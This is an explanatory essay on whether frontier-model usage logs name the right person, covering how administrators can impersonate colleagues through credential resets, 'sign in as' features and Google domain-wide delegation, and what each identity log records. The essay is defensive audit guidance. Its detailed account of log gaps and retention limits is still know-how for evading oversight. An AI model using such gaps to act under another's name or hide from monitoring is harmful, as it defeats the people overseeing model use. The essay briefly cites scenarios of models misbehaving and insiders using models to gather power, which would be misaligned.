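# Administrator impersonation and whether frontier-model usage logs name the right person

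## How a name gets into a usage log

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, keep usage logs, which list the requests that reach a model and attach a name to each. An entry might read "Alice, 02:14, internal model, 40 requests". This records that at 02:14 the program in front of the model accepted a message with Alice's name in it, and that forty requests came through. Concluding that Alice herself sent them takes an inference, usually called attribution, from the name in the log to the person who acted. That inference depends on several systems that the entry does not show.

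The name in a usage log normally comes from an identity provider, the system that checks who a person is and tells other applications. A handful of people run it through super-administrator accounts, which can change any user, role, setting or trust relationship in the identity provider. They can therefore change the conditions under which anyone's name ends up in the log.

Log entries matter a good deal while a model is still inside the company, because outsiders can see little of what staff do with it and the company's own logs are the natural place to look afterwards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) dates the internal use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

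### From the person to the entry

In the innocent case, Alice herself took the action that the log records. She typed a password or touched a security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it, called a device-bound key. A correct password shows that somebody knew the password. A correct response from the security key is better evidence because it proves the device took part, and someone who has merely learned Alice's password cannot supply it. Neither shows who typed the password or touched the device, so the company trusts that only Alice knows the password, or that she still has the device.

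The identity provider then checks whether what it has received exactly matches the credential on file for Alice's account, which is whatever credential someone last enrolled there. If a super-administrator replaced Alice's password at 02:05, the provider accepts the new password from then on and rejects the one Alice remembers.

Most companies use single sign-on, which lets Alice sign in once at the identity provider and then open many applications without giving any of them her password. She has one password to guard instead of thirty, and when she leaves the company an administrator closes one account. But every application relies on the identity provider's identification of the user and usually has no independent way to check it.

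That answer travels as a token, a signed or otherwise trusted message that an application accepts as proof of who is calling and what they may do. A common format is the JSON Web Token, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015) defined in the internet standard *JSON Web Token (JWT)*. Cut down to four fields, Alice's token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "model-gateway",
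  "exp": 1772507400
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the identity provider that produced the token. The subject ("sub") is the user it is about, and the audience ("aud") is the application it is meant for. The expiry ("exp") is the time from which applications must reject the token. It is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 03:10 UTC on 3 March 2026. A real token also carries a signature, which the identity provider computes with its secret signing key. Anyone who holds that key can produce tokens that applications accept.

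The standard calls each field a claim, which it defines as "a piece of information asserted about a subject". An application that validates a token checks that the text is correctly formatted and that the signature matches the contents. It must also reject a token that has expired or that names a different audience. Jones and colleagues add that, for the contents to support a decision about trust, the signing key will typically need to be verifiably under the control of the party that the token names as its issuer. Nobody can establish this by inspecting the token, because a token that an intruder signs with a stolen key passes the same tests as a genuine one.

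A subject need only be unique within its issuer, so "alice" from one identity provider and "alice" from another may be two people, and a company that logs the subject without the issuer can't tell them apart. The standard also makes all four fields optional. Each application decides which ones to require, and one that doesn't require a subject can accept a valid token that identifies no one.

Next the token reaches the model gateway, the program that stands in front of the model, decides which requests get through and, in a typical arrangement, writes the usage log. The gateway checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, but it assumes that the sender is the person the token is about. Tokens are ordinarily bearer tokens, which a client can present "without any additional proof of eligibility beyond the contents of the token itself", as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain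 in the 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Anyone who holds such a token can therefore use it. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen one, and the sample tokens in that standard last a minute in one case and an hour in another.

Finally, the gateway copies the subject into the log. The logged name should match the subject as long as someone picked the right field to copy and nobody has edited the file since.

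Some callers are programs. A program can have its own account, called a service account, so a nightly testing job might appear in the log under a name such as "eval-runner". But a program can also run on Alice's own token. The forty requests at 02:14 may come from a script that she started before she went home, in which case the entry names the right person even though she was asleep at the time. Anyone drawing conclusions from the hour should rule that out first.

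The usage log comes at the end of this chain. Nearer the start, the identity provider keeps a sign-in log, which records authentications and issued tokens, and an administrator log, which records changes to users, roles, settings and trusts. On the innocent night, the sign-in log shows Alice authenticating with her security key at 02:10 and receiving a token for the gateway, and the administrator log has no entry about her. If a super-administrator had instead reset her password at 02:05 and signed in with it, the usage log would be identical, but the administrator log should contain the reset and the sign-in log should show a password sign-in.

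An administrator can put a colleague's name in the log in four ways: resetting a credential, signing in as the colleague, letting a service account act as any user, or adding a federation trust. A federation trust is a setting that lets one system accept sign-ins from another identity provider.

### Acting for someone else, with and without a second name

One party sometimes has a legitimate reason to use another's authority. A support engineer may need to reproduce a fault that only Alice sees, or an application may need to fetch a file for her from a second system. Many applications use the OAuth framework to grant one another limited access on a user's behalf. OAuth's token-exchange standard describes a procedure for such cases, in which a program exchanges one token for another that suits the next system. The new token can take either of two forms, and the form determines what the log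 will contain.

Impersonation means acting as another user, so that the receiving system gets only that user's identity. Jones and colleagues write in the token-exchange standard that when A impersonates B, A is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Some parts of the identity system might record the impersonation, but the standard does not require it.

Delegation with a named actor means acting for another user while the token and the log name both parties. The standard provides a field for this, "act", short for actor. If Bob, an administrator, makes the requests on Alice's behalf, the token becomes:

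```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "model-gateway",
  "exp": 1772507400,
  "act": { "sub": "bob" }
}
```

Here is the same request in the usage log, first under impersonation and then under delegation:

```
02:14   user=alice               internal model   40 requests
02:14   user=alice   actor=bob   internal model   40 requests
```

The first line is also exactly what Alice would have left if she had made the requests herself.

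A company that decides to use delegation everywhere can still lose Bob's name at several points. The program requesting the exchange must send a token for the subject, but a token for the actor is optional. Without the actor's token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. Even when the program sends both, the issuer can decide whether the new token names the actor. The gateway must then process the "act" field. Under the older standard, an application must ignore claims it doesn't understand unless it has a specific requirement to the contrary. A gateway that wasn't programmed to handle "act" will therefore accept Bob's properly labelled token and log only "alice", even though nobody has cheated. An auditor who hears that a company's identity provider supports delegation should ask to see a log line with both names in it.

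Chains can be longer, as when Alice asks an assistant program for something, the assistant calls a second program, and the second program calls the model. The standard allows one "act" field inside another, with the current actor outermost and the earliest actor innermost. The earlier actors are listed for information only, and applications must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. An investigator may care about them most, and would want the gateway to store the whole chain. A related field, "may_act", identifies a party with permission to act for Alice, but doesn't show that the party ever did so.

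AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for a user, make such chains more common. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposed for standardisation, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards contain the "act" field but no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token or to mark what type of entity an actor is. Two companies could therefore record the same agent differently, even if both are careful.

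The issuer writes both the subject and the "act" field, which names the actor, so someone who controls the signing key can leave the actor out or name an uninvolved colleague. Delegation with a named actor therefore makes the record clearer when people follow the procedure, but by itself it adds no protection against a super-administrator who means to deceive.

### Nobody, a group, or the wrong person

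Attribution from a usage log can fail in three ways. The user field may not identify anyone, because it is empty, contains "unknown", or holds only a machine's address. It may identify only a group, because it contains a login that a whole team shares or a service account that any of twelve researchers can use to start a job. Or it may contain the name of someone other than the person who acted.

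A wrong name in a log looks like a right one, so the investigator appears to have her answer already. An empty field would show her that she needs other evidence, such as network records or door badges, and a shared account would give her twelve people to question, eleven of whom have good reason to help. When the log names Alice instead of Bob, Bob escapes suspicion, and Alice has to show that she did not do something at 2:15 a.m., when she was in bed and may have no one to vouch for her. If the company then suspends the account in the log, it locks out Alice and leaves Bob's access unchanged.

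The error also affects systems and audits that rely on the log. Systems that look for unusual behaviour often compare a user's activity with that user's own past. Bob's requests go into Alice's history, where they make her activity look unusual at first and make similar requests look normal later, while Bob's history shows no trace of them. An audit that measures the share of entries with an individual's name will count every wrong name as a success. A company could reach 100% on that measure by eliminating its shared accounts, without fixing the problem of substituted names.

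Wrong names are probably much rarer than shared ones. People share accounts for convenience, but putting a colleague's name on a request generally takes a stolen credential or administrator powers, unless the gateway is carelessly set up. The rarity of wrong names would be more reassuring if the errors were random. Someone who substitutes a name chooses which entry to falsify and will tend to choose one that matters, so even a log with very few errors may be wrong about the entry that people dispute.

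### Why companies log their own staff

Recording customers' use of a model is obviously useful, if only for billing. More recently, people have also argued for recording employees' use, for two rather different reasons.

One reason to log usage is that the model itself may misbehave. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, reviewed leading developers' public materials and concluded that their internal use of AI was largely unmonitored, even though the models were writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. He asks companies at a minimum to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on worrying patterns, and he expects that more capable models will need controls that can intervene during a session. In March 2026, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal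 coding agents for risky conduct* reported that OpenAI now reviews its coding agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. The name in the log is secondary for this purpose, because Adler is looking for misbehaviour in the content of the session and wants the monitoring even where a company fully trusts its employees.

The other ground is that people may misuse the model, and this is where the name matters most. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to a next-generation system and over time, by design or by drift, begin to use it to gather power for themselves. Large-scale corporate wrongdoing has usually needed many employees, who leave a paper trail and sometimes object. A sufficiently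 capable model could do their work, so the group might gather power undetected and unconstrained. The report's proposed remedies include audit logging, access tokens that expire, daily reviews of internal usage and regular audits of who has permission to do what.

The scenario is hypothetical, as Stix and colleagues say. The logs are worth having even if one doubts the more dramatic versions, which extend to a coup against an elected government. Delaney and colleagues start with a more familiar threat, an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. They note that some staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's safety filters. In their guide, they ask developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how they monitor access to internal models and whether they log all interactions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned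 with risks from AI, has asked companies a similar question in a survey. The guide's list of evidence about insiders' opportunities has no item on how a name gets attached to an interaction. The main American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not fill this gap. They require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but set no minimum standard for the plan.

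A usage log can replace the paper trail only if it holds up against a small group of insiders with unusual access, which is a much harder test than catching a careless employee. The executive in the Apollo scenario would need either to be a super-administrator or to have the cooperation of one.

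## Resetting a colleague's credentials or signing in as them

An administrator can appear in the logs as Alice by resetting her credentials and signing in with the new ones, or by using a feature that opens her account without any credentials. Identity providers offer resets because people forget passwords and lose phones. Many business applications have a button labelled "log in as" or "impersonate", which support staff use to see what a user sees.

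### Who may reset whom

Bob, the administrator, can set a new password for Alice. He can also remove her second factor, typically an app on her phone that confirms sign-ins, so that the account will accept a replacement. In some products he can enrol the replacement himself. Or he can issue a temporary code that works in place of her usual credentials.

If Bob resets Alice's password, he may know the new one. Google's *Reset a user's password* describes how an administrator can type a password or have the system generate one, and then copy it. The administrator can also choose whether to email it to Alice and whether to make her change it at her next sign-in. Until she changes it, a sign-in with that password could come from either of them.

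The temporary code in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, is the Temporary Access Pass. According to Microsoft's *Configure Temporary Access Pass to register passwordless authentication methods*, a pass lasts an hour by default and up to 30 days if the company allows it. People mainly use it to sign in and register a lasting credential, such as a security key. This slightly weakens the evidence from device-bound keys, because Bob may have used a pass to register a key to a colleague's account and kept the key. Some companies have a second identity provider handle sign-ins for Entra, but someone with a pass signs in at Entra directly, so the second provider's sign-in log will have no entry.

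The main products stop lesser administrators from resetting the credentials of more powerful ones. Microsoft lists six Entra roles that can reset the password of a user with no administrator role. Only two of them, Global Administrator (Entra's name for a super-administrator) and Privileged Authentication Administrator, can reset a Global Administrator's password. Google lets only super-administrators reset another administrator's password. Okta's *Standard administrator roles and permissions* lets four roles, down to the help desk, reset passwords and second factors. Its table marks the actions that lesser roles may take against super-administrators. Resets are not marked, which implies that lesser roles may not reset a super-administrator's credentials. SecurID's *Administrative Role Scope and Permissions* leaves more of this protection to the customer, who should require two credentials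 and make sure that the lesser administrator cannot change both.

These limits protect administrators, and permission to use an unreleased model is not an administrator role. By default, a help-desk employee can therefore reset the password of a researcher like Alice who has that permission. Microsoft advises companies to have fewer than five Global Administrators, but many more people may be able to reset Alice's password. In Entra, if she belongs to a role-assignable group, which is one that can hold administrator roles, only the two highest roles can reset it. A company could protect everyone with access to its internal models by putting them in such a group.

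A new password isn't enough for Bob to sign in if the company also requires a second factor. In Entra, issuing a Temporary Access Pass requires at least the Authentication Administrator role. Okta's help-desk role can reset both the password and the second factor, and customers cannot remove either permission from the role, according to Okta's *Is it Possible to Remove "Reset Password" Permissions from the Help Desk*.

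Investigators should also look for edits to Alice's contact details. In Entra, an administrator who can reset a user's password can also change the phone numbers and email addresses used in self-service reset, which lets users replace a forgotten password without an administrator. Microsoft announced that from autumn 2026 self-service reset would accept only methods the user has registered, which should make such edits less useful to an impostor.

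### The traces of a reset

A password reset is hard for its target to miss. At Google, once Bob resets Alice's password and sign-in cookies, she loses all her active sessions and needs the new password to sign back in. She will probably call the help desk, which can check the administrator log for the reset and who made it. The sign-in log may also show her failed attempts with the old password, and if Bob enrolled a phone, her account will include a device she has never seen.

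Alice is less likely to notice a Temporary Access Pass than a password reset, because the pass doesn't replace her password and she can go on working as before. She would see an entry for it if she opened her security settings, but few people do that without a reason. Depending on the company's settings, the session Bob starts with the pass can outlast it, so an investigator can't assume that his access ended when the pass expired.

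An email to Alice would alert her to a secret reset, but the standard notices don't cover every reset. Okta can email users when their password changes, but according to Okta's *Password changed notification for end users*, it sends nothing when an administrator sets a temporary password or changes the password through the API. Okta's *General Security* adds that the email does go out once the user replaces the temporary password. Okta's *Authenticator reset notifications for end users* and *Authenticator enrolled notification email for end users* describe further emails that companies can turn on for changes to second factors, whether an administrator or Alice makes them.

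Microsoft describes two notices. One goes to the user, and the other goes to all Global Administrators when another administrator's password changes. Both belong to self-service reset, so a company should test whether Alice is notified when Bob resets her password. The notice to administrators is off by default, according to Tenable's *2.11 Ensure That 'Notify all admins when other admins reset their password?'*, a configuration check. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, turns both on in its blueprint for government systems. These emails help little if they arrive in a mailbox that Bob can now open, since he can delete them before Alice sees them.

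Microsoft (2026) investigated an intruder it calls Storm-2949, who took over the accounts of several employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, and then stole data from their organisation's cloud systems. Microsoft concludes with high confidence that the intruder deceived employees into approving self-service resets of their own accounts. No administrator made the resets. The takeovers left the accounts with new passwords and with the intruder's phone enrolled in place of the owners' phone numbers and authenticator apps, so the owners could not sign in.

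The intruder then stole files while signed in as the victims, in one instance downloading thousands from OneDrive in a single action. The intruder repeated the theft with each captured account, probably because different employees could open different folders. Anyone who relied on the file logs alone would have suspected several innocent employees.

Microsoft lists security alerts that correspond to these traces, including one for the suspicious addition of a strong authentication device and one for a sign-in to a web application after someone has tampered with a phone number. Many of the other alerts depend on where a sign-in came from, and are triggered by known attackers' addresses, unusual browsers, or "impossible travel", meaning two sign-ins too far apart for one person to have made both. Bob, working on the company's own network with a company laptop, would set off few of those. But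 his reset should normally be recorded under his own name, whereas Storm-2949 used self-service resets, which look like the account holder's own doing.

Storm-2949 also tried to add a credential to an application's account but lacked permission. Other intruders have gone further into the identity system, as in the 2023 attacks on Okta customers and the ransomware case described in Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025).

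### Signing in as a user

A "sign in as" feature doesn't change Alice's credentials. Her password still works, her sessions stay open and no new phone appears on her account, so she is less likely to notice than after a reset. The company therefore depends on the application's own log to find out that Bob signed in as her.

Four business software companies document the feature in enough detail to compare. Salesforce's *LoginAsEvent* covers its customer-management software, ServiceNow's *User impersonation auditing* covers its workflow software, and Adobe's *Log in as another user* covers Workfront, its project-management program. Oracle's *Impersonation Audit* covers its business applications, where users themselves choose who may act for them.

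| Product | Who may use it | How the user may know | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Administrators | She may have to grant access first, depending on the organisation's settings | The usernames of both people |
| ServiceNow | Administrators | The auditing feature includes no notice to her | Only the user in the standard trail; both people once the company adds a plugin |
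| Adobe Workfront | System and group administrators | An item that the administrator changed shows who made the change on her behalf | Both people, and a reader can filter by either |
| Oracle applications | People the user has designated | She designated them | The impersonator's actions, which a reader can filter by impersonated user |

Whether the records still name Bob depends on the default settings. ServiceNow warns that impersonation is "indistinguishable from regular user activity in a standard audit trail". The plugin solves this by recording both people, the start and end of each session and every action in between. But ServiceNow keeps those records for only seven days unless an administrator changes the setting, so if Alice first hears of a disputed entry two weeks later, the evidence may be gone.

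Salesforce charges extra for its detailed records. Its *Login As Event Type* describes one that lists the pages an administrator opened while logged in as someone else, with both people's identifiers on each entry. The more basic setup audit trail covers at least 180 days. Salesforce's *SetupAuditTrail* includes a field for the administrator who made a change while logged in as another user. Packt's *Logging in as another user*, an older handbook, notes that the trail always records when such a session starts and ends.

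Oracle turns impersonation auditing on by default, and it stays on even if a company disables other auditing for an application. But it covers only certain types of business record, and a separate setting can turn it off. An auditor who relies on such a log should check that impersonation auditing was on at the time in question and find out who could have changed the setting.

Attribution also depends on which log field holds the administrator's name. In the learning platform Brightspace, events during an impersonation session list the impersonated user as the actor and put the impersonator in an additional field, according to D2L's *Impersonation_Begin Event* (2025). Anyone who exports only the actor column will lose Bob's name. Port, which makes a portal for software developers, logs the action under the administrator's own name. In *Use the impersonated user as the triggered by value in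 run payloads*, a customer, Honzik, asked for the user's name instead because the existing behaviour got in the way of support work. Port replied that the behaviour was intentional. Port's design is safer for attribution because even a careless export identifies the person who acted.

Some fields are misleading even when the main log is accurate. In *Do not count / update login specific fields*, a Workfront customer complained in 2024 that "Log in as" also updates the user's last login date and login count. A recent login date in Workfront therefore doesn't prove that the user signed in.

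These logs cover only the applications that keep them. Suppose an AI company's staff use an internal model through a chat program with a "sign in as" button. The chat program may record that Bob opened Alice's account, but the usage log will contain only Alice's name unless the program also sends the gateway a token that identifies Bob as the actor.

If the "sign in as" feature passes Bob's name on and the gateway records it, the feature preserves attribution better than a reset, because his name is attached to every request he makes. After a reset, his name appears only once, in the administrator log, and everything he does afterwards looks like Alice's work. A company that forbids "sign in as" on privacy grounds should therefore consider whether its support staff will reset passwords to reproduce faults instead, which would cause the logs to attribute more requests to the wrong person.

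### Joining the reset to the request

An impostor may be able to hide even when the system logs every reset, because the entry doesn't always identify who made it. Entra seems to log every temporary code issued, according to techbrandon, a practitioner's guide, and Oracle's *Admin Entry Log* (2021) describes a log that holds both password resets and administrators' sign-ins as users. But on a forum for the business-software maker IFS, KeyYasusW (2026), in *Regarding recording the executing account in AdminEvents*, asked whether the log recorded which account had carried out an action. The accepted answer was that it did not, and that there was no way to find out. An administrator there can see that someone set a temporary password for Alice, but can't see who set it.

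Even if the administrator log is complete, someone has to use the sign-in log to connect Bob's entry to the forty requests. That person must look back far enough, because Bob can issue a pass on Monday and use it on Thursday. They also need a reason to look, because in a company of 2,000 people who each need one reset a year, help-desk staff do about eight every working day, and nearly all are legitimate.

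A legitimate reset can look exactly like a malicious one. The University of Illinois' *MFA, How to Create a Temporary Access Pass (TAP)* describes a typical recovery, in which the help desk checks the user's identity on a video call and issues a pass, and the user signs in with it and registers a new MFA method. The table below applies that procedure to Alice, first when she has lost her phone and then when Bob has invented the loss.

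| Time (UTC) | Log entry in both cases | Lost phone | Hostile reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Administrator log: bob issued a Temporary Access Pass for alice | Alice, at a conference in Singapore, has shown her face on a video call | Nobody has called, and Alice is asleep at home |
| 02:08 | Sign-in log: alice signed in with the pass | Alice enters the code | Bob enters the code |
| 02:10 | Administrator log: alice registered an authenticator app | It is on her replacement phone | It is on a phone in Bob's drawer |
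| 02:14 | Usage log: alice, internal model, 40 requests | Alice catches up on her work | Bob uses the model |

A full sign-in log would also contain the network address, which could make matters worse. Alice's genuine sign-in comes from an unfamiliar hotel in Singapore, and Bob's comes from the office. An alert for unusual locations would go off for her sign-in but not his.

Most of the evidence that distinguishes the two cases is outside these logs. There should be a record of the video call, ideally one that Bob can't write himself, and Alice can say whether she lost a phone. Whether the old phone is still in use is also evidence. Microsoft advises people who have lost a device to remove it from their account, and a phone that is really gone will not confirm any more sign-ins. If Alice's old phone confirms a sign-in the next morning, either she has found it or she never lost it.

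## Service accounts that may act as any user

After a reset, or with a "sign in as" button, Bob works by hand in one colleague's account at a time. Google Workspace, an office suite whose accounts many companies also use for single sign-on, has a setting called domain-wide delegation that lets a program act as anyone in the organisation. The program doesn't need Alice's password, phone or consent, and it leaves her sessions open and her credentials unchanged.

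Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* gives ordinary reasons for using the setting. Migration and synchronisation tools copy every user's content into Workspace from another service, and an internal tool may add events to everyone's calendar. Backup products also need access to every user's data. A company of 2,000 people could ask each person to approve the backup program, but the backup would then omit anyone who didn't respond. Companies can also use the setting for apps that employees open themselves, so that employees don't have to go through a consent screen.

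### How a program gets access as Alice

Only a super-administrator can authorise a program for domain-wide delegation. They enter the program's client ID, which is Google's identifier for it, and a list of scopes. A scope is a permission, such as reading Drive files or managing calendars. The list may include any scope Google defines for its APIs, the interfaces through which programs call its services. If the company has turned on multi-party approval, a second super-administrator must agree. The change can take up to 24 hours to take effect, but is usually faster.

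The super-administrator doesn't choose which users the program may act as. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* explains that scopes limit the types of data a service account can reach but "don't restrict which users the service account can impersonate". According to Google's general guide to service accounts, those users include super-administrators. A super-administrator who approves a calendar tool for the marketing team therefore also gives it access to the chief executive's calendar.

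Scopes still limit what a service account can do. In *Using domain-wide-delegation on Google Cloud without service account keys*, Johannes Passing gives the example of a service account that only has permission to read from BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and can do nothing else even while acting as a super-administrator. Alice's own permissions should also limit the program, because Google treats the request as hers.

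To get access, the program writes a short JSON Web Token and signs it with a key that belongs to its service account. With simplified values, the request looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "backup-tool",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "read Drive files",
  "aud": "Google's token service",
  "exp": 1772507400
}
```

The issuer is the service account, and the subject is the user it would act as. Google returns a short-lived access token for Alice. Passing's later *Using domain-wide delegation without service account keys, Java edition* (2025) describes the same exchange.

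The request names both the service account and Alice, but the access token is Alice's. Google's developer documentation describes a program in this position as "acting as a domain user, not as the service account itself". Under the token-exchange standard's definitions, domain-wide delegation is therefore impersonation, despite its name. The log identifies the program only if the receiving service records it in a second field, which Google's own services increasingly do.

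### What Google's logs contain

The grant leaves an entry in the administrator log that identifies the super-administrator, the program and the scopes. Elastic's *Google Workspace API Access Granted via Domain-Wide Delegation* (2020), a detection rule the security company still updates, looks for this entry. Revoking the grant produces another entry. Elastic warns that entries can take up to three days to appear, and that the access survives password resets. The grant may be years older than the activity in dispute. If a super-administrator approved the backup tool in 2021, the administrator log for last night will have no entry for that approval.

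Investigators can start with Google's token log to trace the program's later activity. Google (2019) added an event that shows the API methods that outside apps call on users' behalf. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* gives the message format as "{app_name} called {method_name} on behalf of {actor}". The entry also includes the client ID and the number of bytes in the response, which helps investigators tell whether the program viewed one file or copied thousands.

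As in Brightspace's log, the "actor" is Alice, so an export of only that column omits the program. The token log also includes apps that Alice approved herself, so an "on behalf of" entry doesn't prove that anyone used domain-wide delegation.

A newer log makes that clearer. Google announced it in *Better understand app access with the new Access Evaluation log event* (2025) and, at the end of that year, added it to the Reports API, which companies use to export their logs (Google, 2025). When a service account gets access as a user, the log records an event called "Allow Token Impersonation". Google's *Access Evaluation Audit Activity Events* gives its message as "{service_account} impersonation access for {actor} was allowed due to {configuration_source}". The entry identifies both the service account and the user, and the configuration source can show that access was allowed because of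 domain-wide delegation. Ordinary app requests can have the same source, because companies also use domain-wide delegation to skip consent screens. A search for impersonation should therefore include the event's name.

This log is a poor guide to how often a program acted, or when. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* explains that duplicate events produce no entry for 24 hours after the first. Suppose a backup tool gets access as Alice at 01:00 every night. If somebody uses the tool to get access as Alice at 02:14, from the same network address and with the same scopes, there may be no second entry. Its absence wouldn't show that Alice made the 02:14 request herself.

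The most direct evidence is a field called "impersonation", which can accompany each action. Google's *Class Activity.ActorData.ApplicationInfoData* defines it as "Whether the application was impersonating a user" and lists it beside the application's name and client ID. In Google's *Drive log events*, the value "true" means that an application used domain-wide delegation to make the request on a user's behalf. A Drive entry for Alice might look like this:

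```
02:14   actor=alice   event=Item content accessed   app=backup-tool   impersonation=true
```

Google documents the impersonation field most clearly for the Drive log. The field belongs to a group of details called "actor application info", which Google has been adding to other logs. According to Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026), administrators became able to filter the Gmail log by these details in March 2026. In an April announcement with the same title, Google extended them to the logs for Chrome, Voice, Groups, Meet, Assignments and Admin data actions. Neither announcement mentions the impersonation field, so a company can't assume that all these logs fill it in. The company could check by making a harmless request through an approved program and seeing which logs do.

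The field's start date is also uncertain. An older version of Google's Drive help page doesn't list the field, and Google's release notes through the end of 2025 don't mention it. Google's *Change log for WORKSPACE_ACTIVITY* shows that Google's security product began reading the field on 7 November 2025, so it existed by then. Google's definition also allows the field to be absent, which is different from "false". A missing impersonation value in a 2023 entry therefore doesn't show that Alice acted in person.

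Until 28 May 2024, Drive logs omitted downloads that programs made through Workspace APIs, according to Google's *Introducing audit logs for these API-based actions* (2024). For a dispute about an earlier download, the token log is the better place to look, if the company kept a copy.

### Programs that use everyone's name

These entries can be common. Afi, a company that sells backups for Workspace, explains in a notice to customers that it must act as a Workspace user for everything it does there, so its file downloads appear in Google's audit log as if the user had started them. It backs up each person's data as that person, each shared drive as one of the drive's managers, and the company directory as a super-administrator. Afi publishes two application IDs that customers can use to recognise its activity and filter it out.

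At a company with 2,000 employees, a daily backup may create log entries under all 2,000 names for actions that none of those people took. Anyone who finds heavy downloading under an employee's name at two in the morning should check the application ID before calling that employee. The value "impersonation=true" does not by itself indicate an attack, since a legitimate backup produces it every night.

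Filtering out a backup program's ID removes every request under that ID, whoever caused it. This matters most for tools that a company runs itself. If Bob can use the internal backup tool's service account, a filter that hides the nightly backups will also hide his requests. Keeping the entries and comparing them with the tool's job records would be safer. If the tool has no record of a job at 02:14 but Drive's log shows forty file accesses under the tool's ID, someone should find out why.

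Tools that collect logs for investigators can also make a program's activity look like an administrator's. Panther, which makes security monitoring software, tells customers that its Workspace connection needs an administrator's email address because a service account can't read the organisation's logs directly. The program has to act as that administrator, so some of the administrator's apparent activity will come from the log collector.

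Since autumn 2025, the Gmail log has also recorded an event with the client type "API" and Gemini as the application when Gemini reads a user's email on their behalf, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025). An event with the client type "API" may therefore come from Alice asking an assistant to summarise her inbox. Google's *OAuth log events* also lists fields for an AI agent's ID, name and product, but the product field so far works only for flows built in Google Workspace Studio.

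### From the program to the person

If the log shows that a program acted as Alice, she is no longer the obvious suspect. She could still be responsible, because she may have clicked a button in an internal tool that then acted for her. The investigator knows which program acted but must still find out who triggered it.

The super-administrator who approved the grant may have had no part in the impersonation. Once the grant exists, anyone who can sign requests as the service account can use it. These people are often engineers who manage the company's cloud systems and have no administrator role in the identity provider. A company might have four super-administrators and thirty engineers with the Editor role on the cloud project that contains the service account. According to Google's guide, this role lets its holder create a key for a service account. So Bob could act as Alice without being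 a super-administrator, as long as a super-administrator had approved the grant.

Someone with the Service Account Token Creator role can act as the service account without downloading a key. If the company grants that role for a whole project, it covers every service account in the project, including the one with domain-wide delegation. Anyone who can change a service account's access policy can give themselves the role.

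The traces depend on how the person uses the service account:

| How someone uses the service account | Who can do it | What Google Cloud's logs show about the person |
|---|---|---|
| With a downloaded key | Anyone who has a copy | No reliable identification |
| By asking Google to sign with a key that Google holds | People with a suitable role | The person's account, if the company has turned on the necessary logs |
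| Through a machine that has permission to request signatures | Anyone who can run code there with access to the machine's credentials | The machine's service account, which several people may be able to use |

The downloaded key is the worst case for attribution. Google warns that "there is no reliable way to tell who used the key". Its *Best practices for managing service account keys* lists this among the threats, since the holder can hide their identity behind the service account. An investigator can still look for who created the key or had access to where the company stored it, but that may leave a dozen people.

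Google recommends that companies avoid downloaded keys and have Google sign the requests instead. Passing describes running the program under one service account and having it ask Google to sign as a second service account, which has the delegation. The signing key never leaves Google, so nobody can copy it. But by default any code on a Google Cloud machine can get a token for the machine's service account, so anyone who can run code on the program's machine may be able to request the signatures. To identify that person, the investigator needs the machine's login records.

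Even when an engineer asks for a signature directly, the company may have no record of the request. Companies must turn on Google Cloud's data access logs for Identity and Access Management, the platform's permission system, to capture every case of someone acting as a service account. An auditor should check that these logs are on before an incident, because turning them on afterwards won't recover the missing entries.

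If a company uses an outside vendor, the records of who used a service account may be held elsewhere. Afi publishes the same application IDs for all its customers, which suggests that it runs the service accounts itself. If so, the people who can use them work at Afi, and customers would have to ask Afi for the records.

Domain-wide delegation can also put the wrong name in the administrator log. If Bob resets Alice's password in the ordinary way, the log should show that he did it. But a program with permission to manage users can act as Carol, a super-administrator, and change the password in her name. An investigator who relies only on this log would then shift suspicion from Alice to Carol, though both are innocent. Before questioning Carol, the investigator should check whether a program was involved and who could control it.

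### When delegated access reaches a model

Domain-wide delegation can put Alice's name directly in a usage log only if the model service accepts Google access tokens. Google Cloud's service for calling Gemini models, long sold as Vertex AI, accepts them but requires a broad scope called "cloud-platform", which covers most Google Cloud services. A program whose scopes cover only calendars can't call Gemini as Alice. Super-administrators can delegate any Google API scope, and Passing's BigQuery example shows that delegation extends beyond office applications. A program with the cloud-platform scope should therefore be able to call Gemini as Alice, provided that she has permission to use the model in that cloud project.

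An auditor can check the company's list of delegated programs, which shows each program's scopes. The company should explain why any program has the cloud-platform scope, since most backup and calendar tools don't need it.

It is less clear whether the resulting entry would reveal the program. Google Cloud's audit logs can include a section that identifies who acted as a service account, but Google's guide describes no matching section for a service account acting as a person. The token log has product categories for Gmail, Drive and other Workspace services but none for Gemini or Google Cloud, so any such calls that it includes may be listed under "other". A company that relies on these logs should make a test call through a delegated program and check whether they record anything besides Alice's name.

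Many model gateways are outside Google's systems and use Google only for single sign-on. A delegated access token shouldn't grant access to them, because it is for calling Google's APIs, and the gateway expects a sign-in token with the gateway as its audience. Service accounts also can't sign in through a browser, according to Google's guide, so the program can't complete the sign-in page as Alice. But if a gateway accepted any valid Google access token and used Google to look up the token's user, it would record Alice's name in the usage log.

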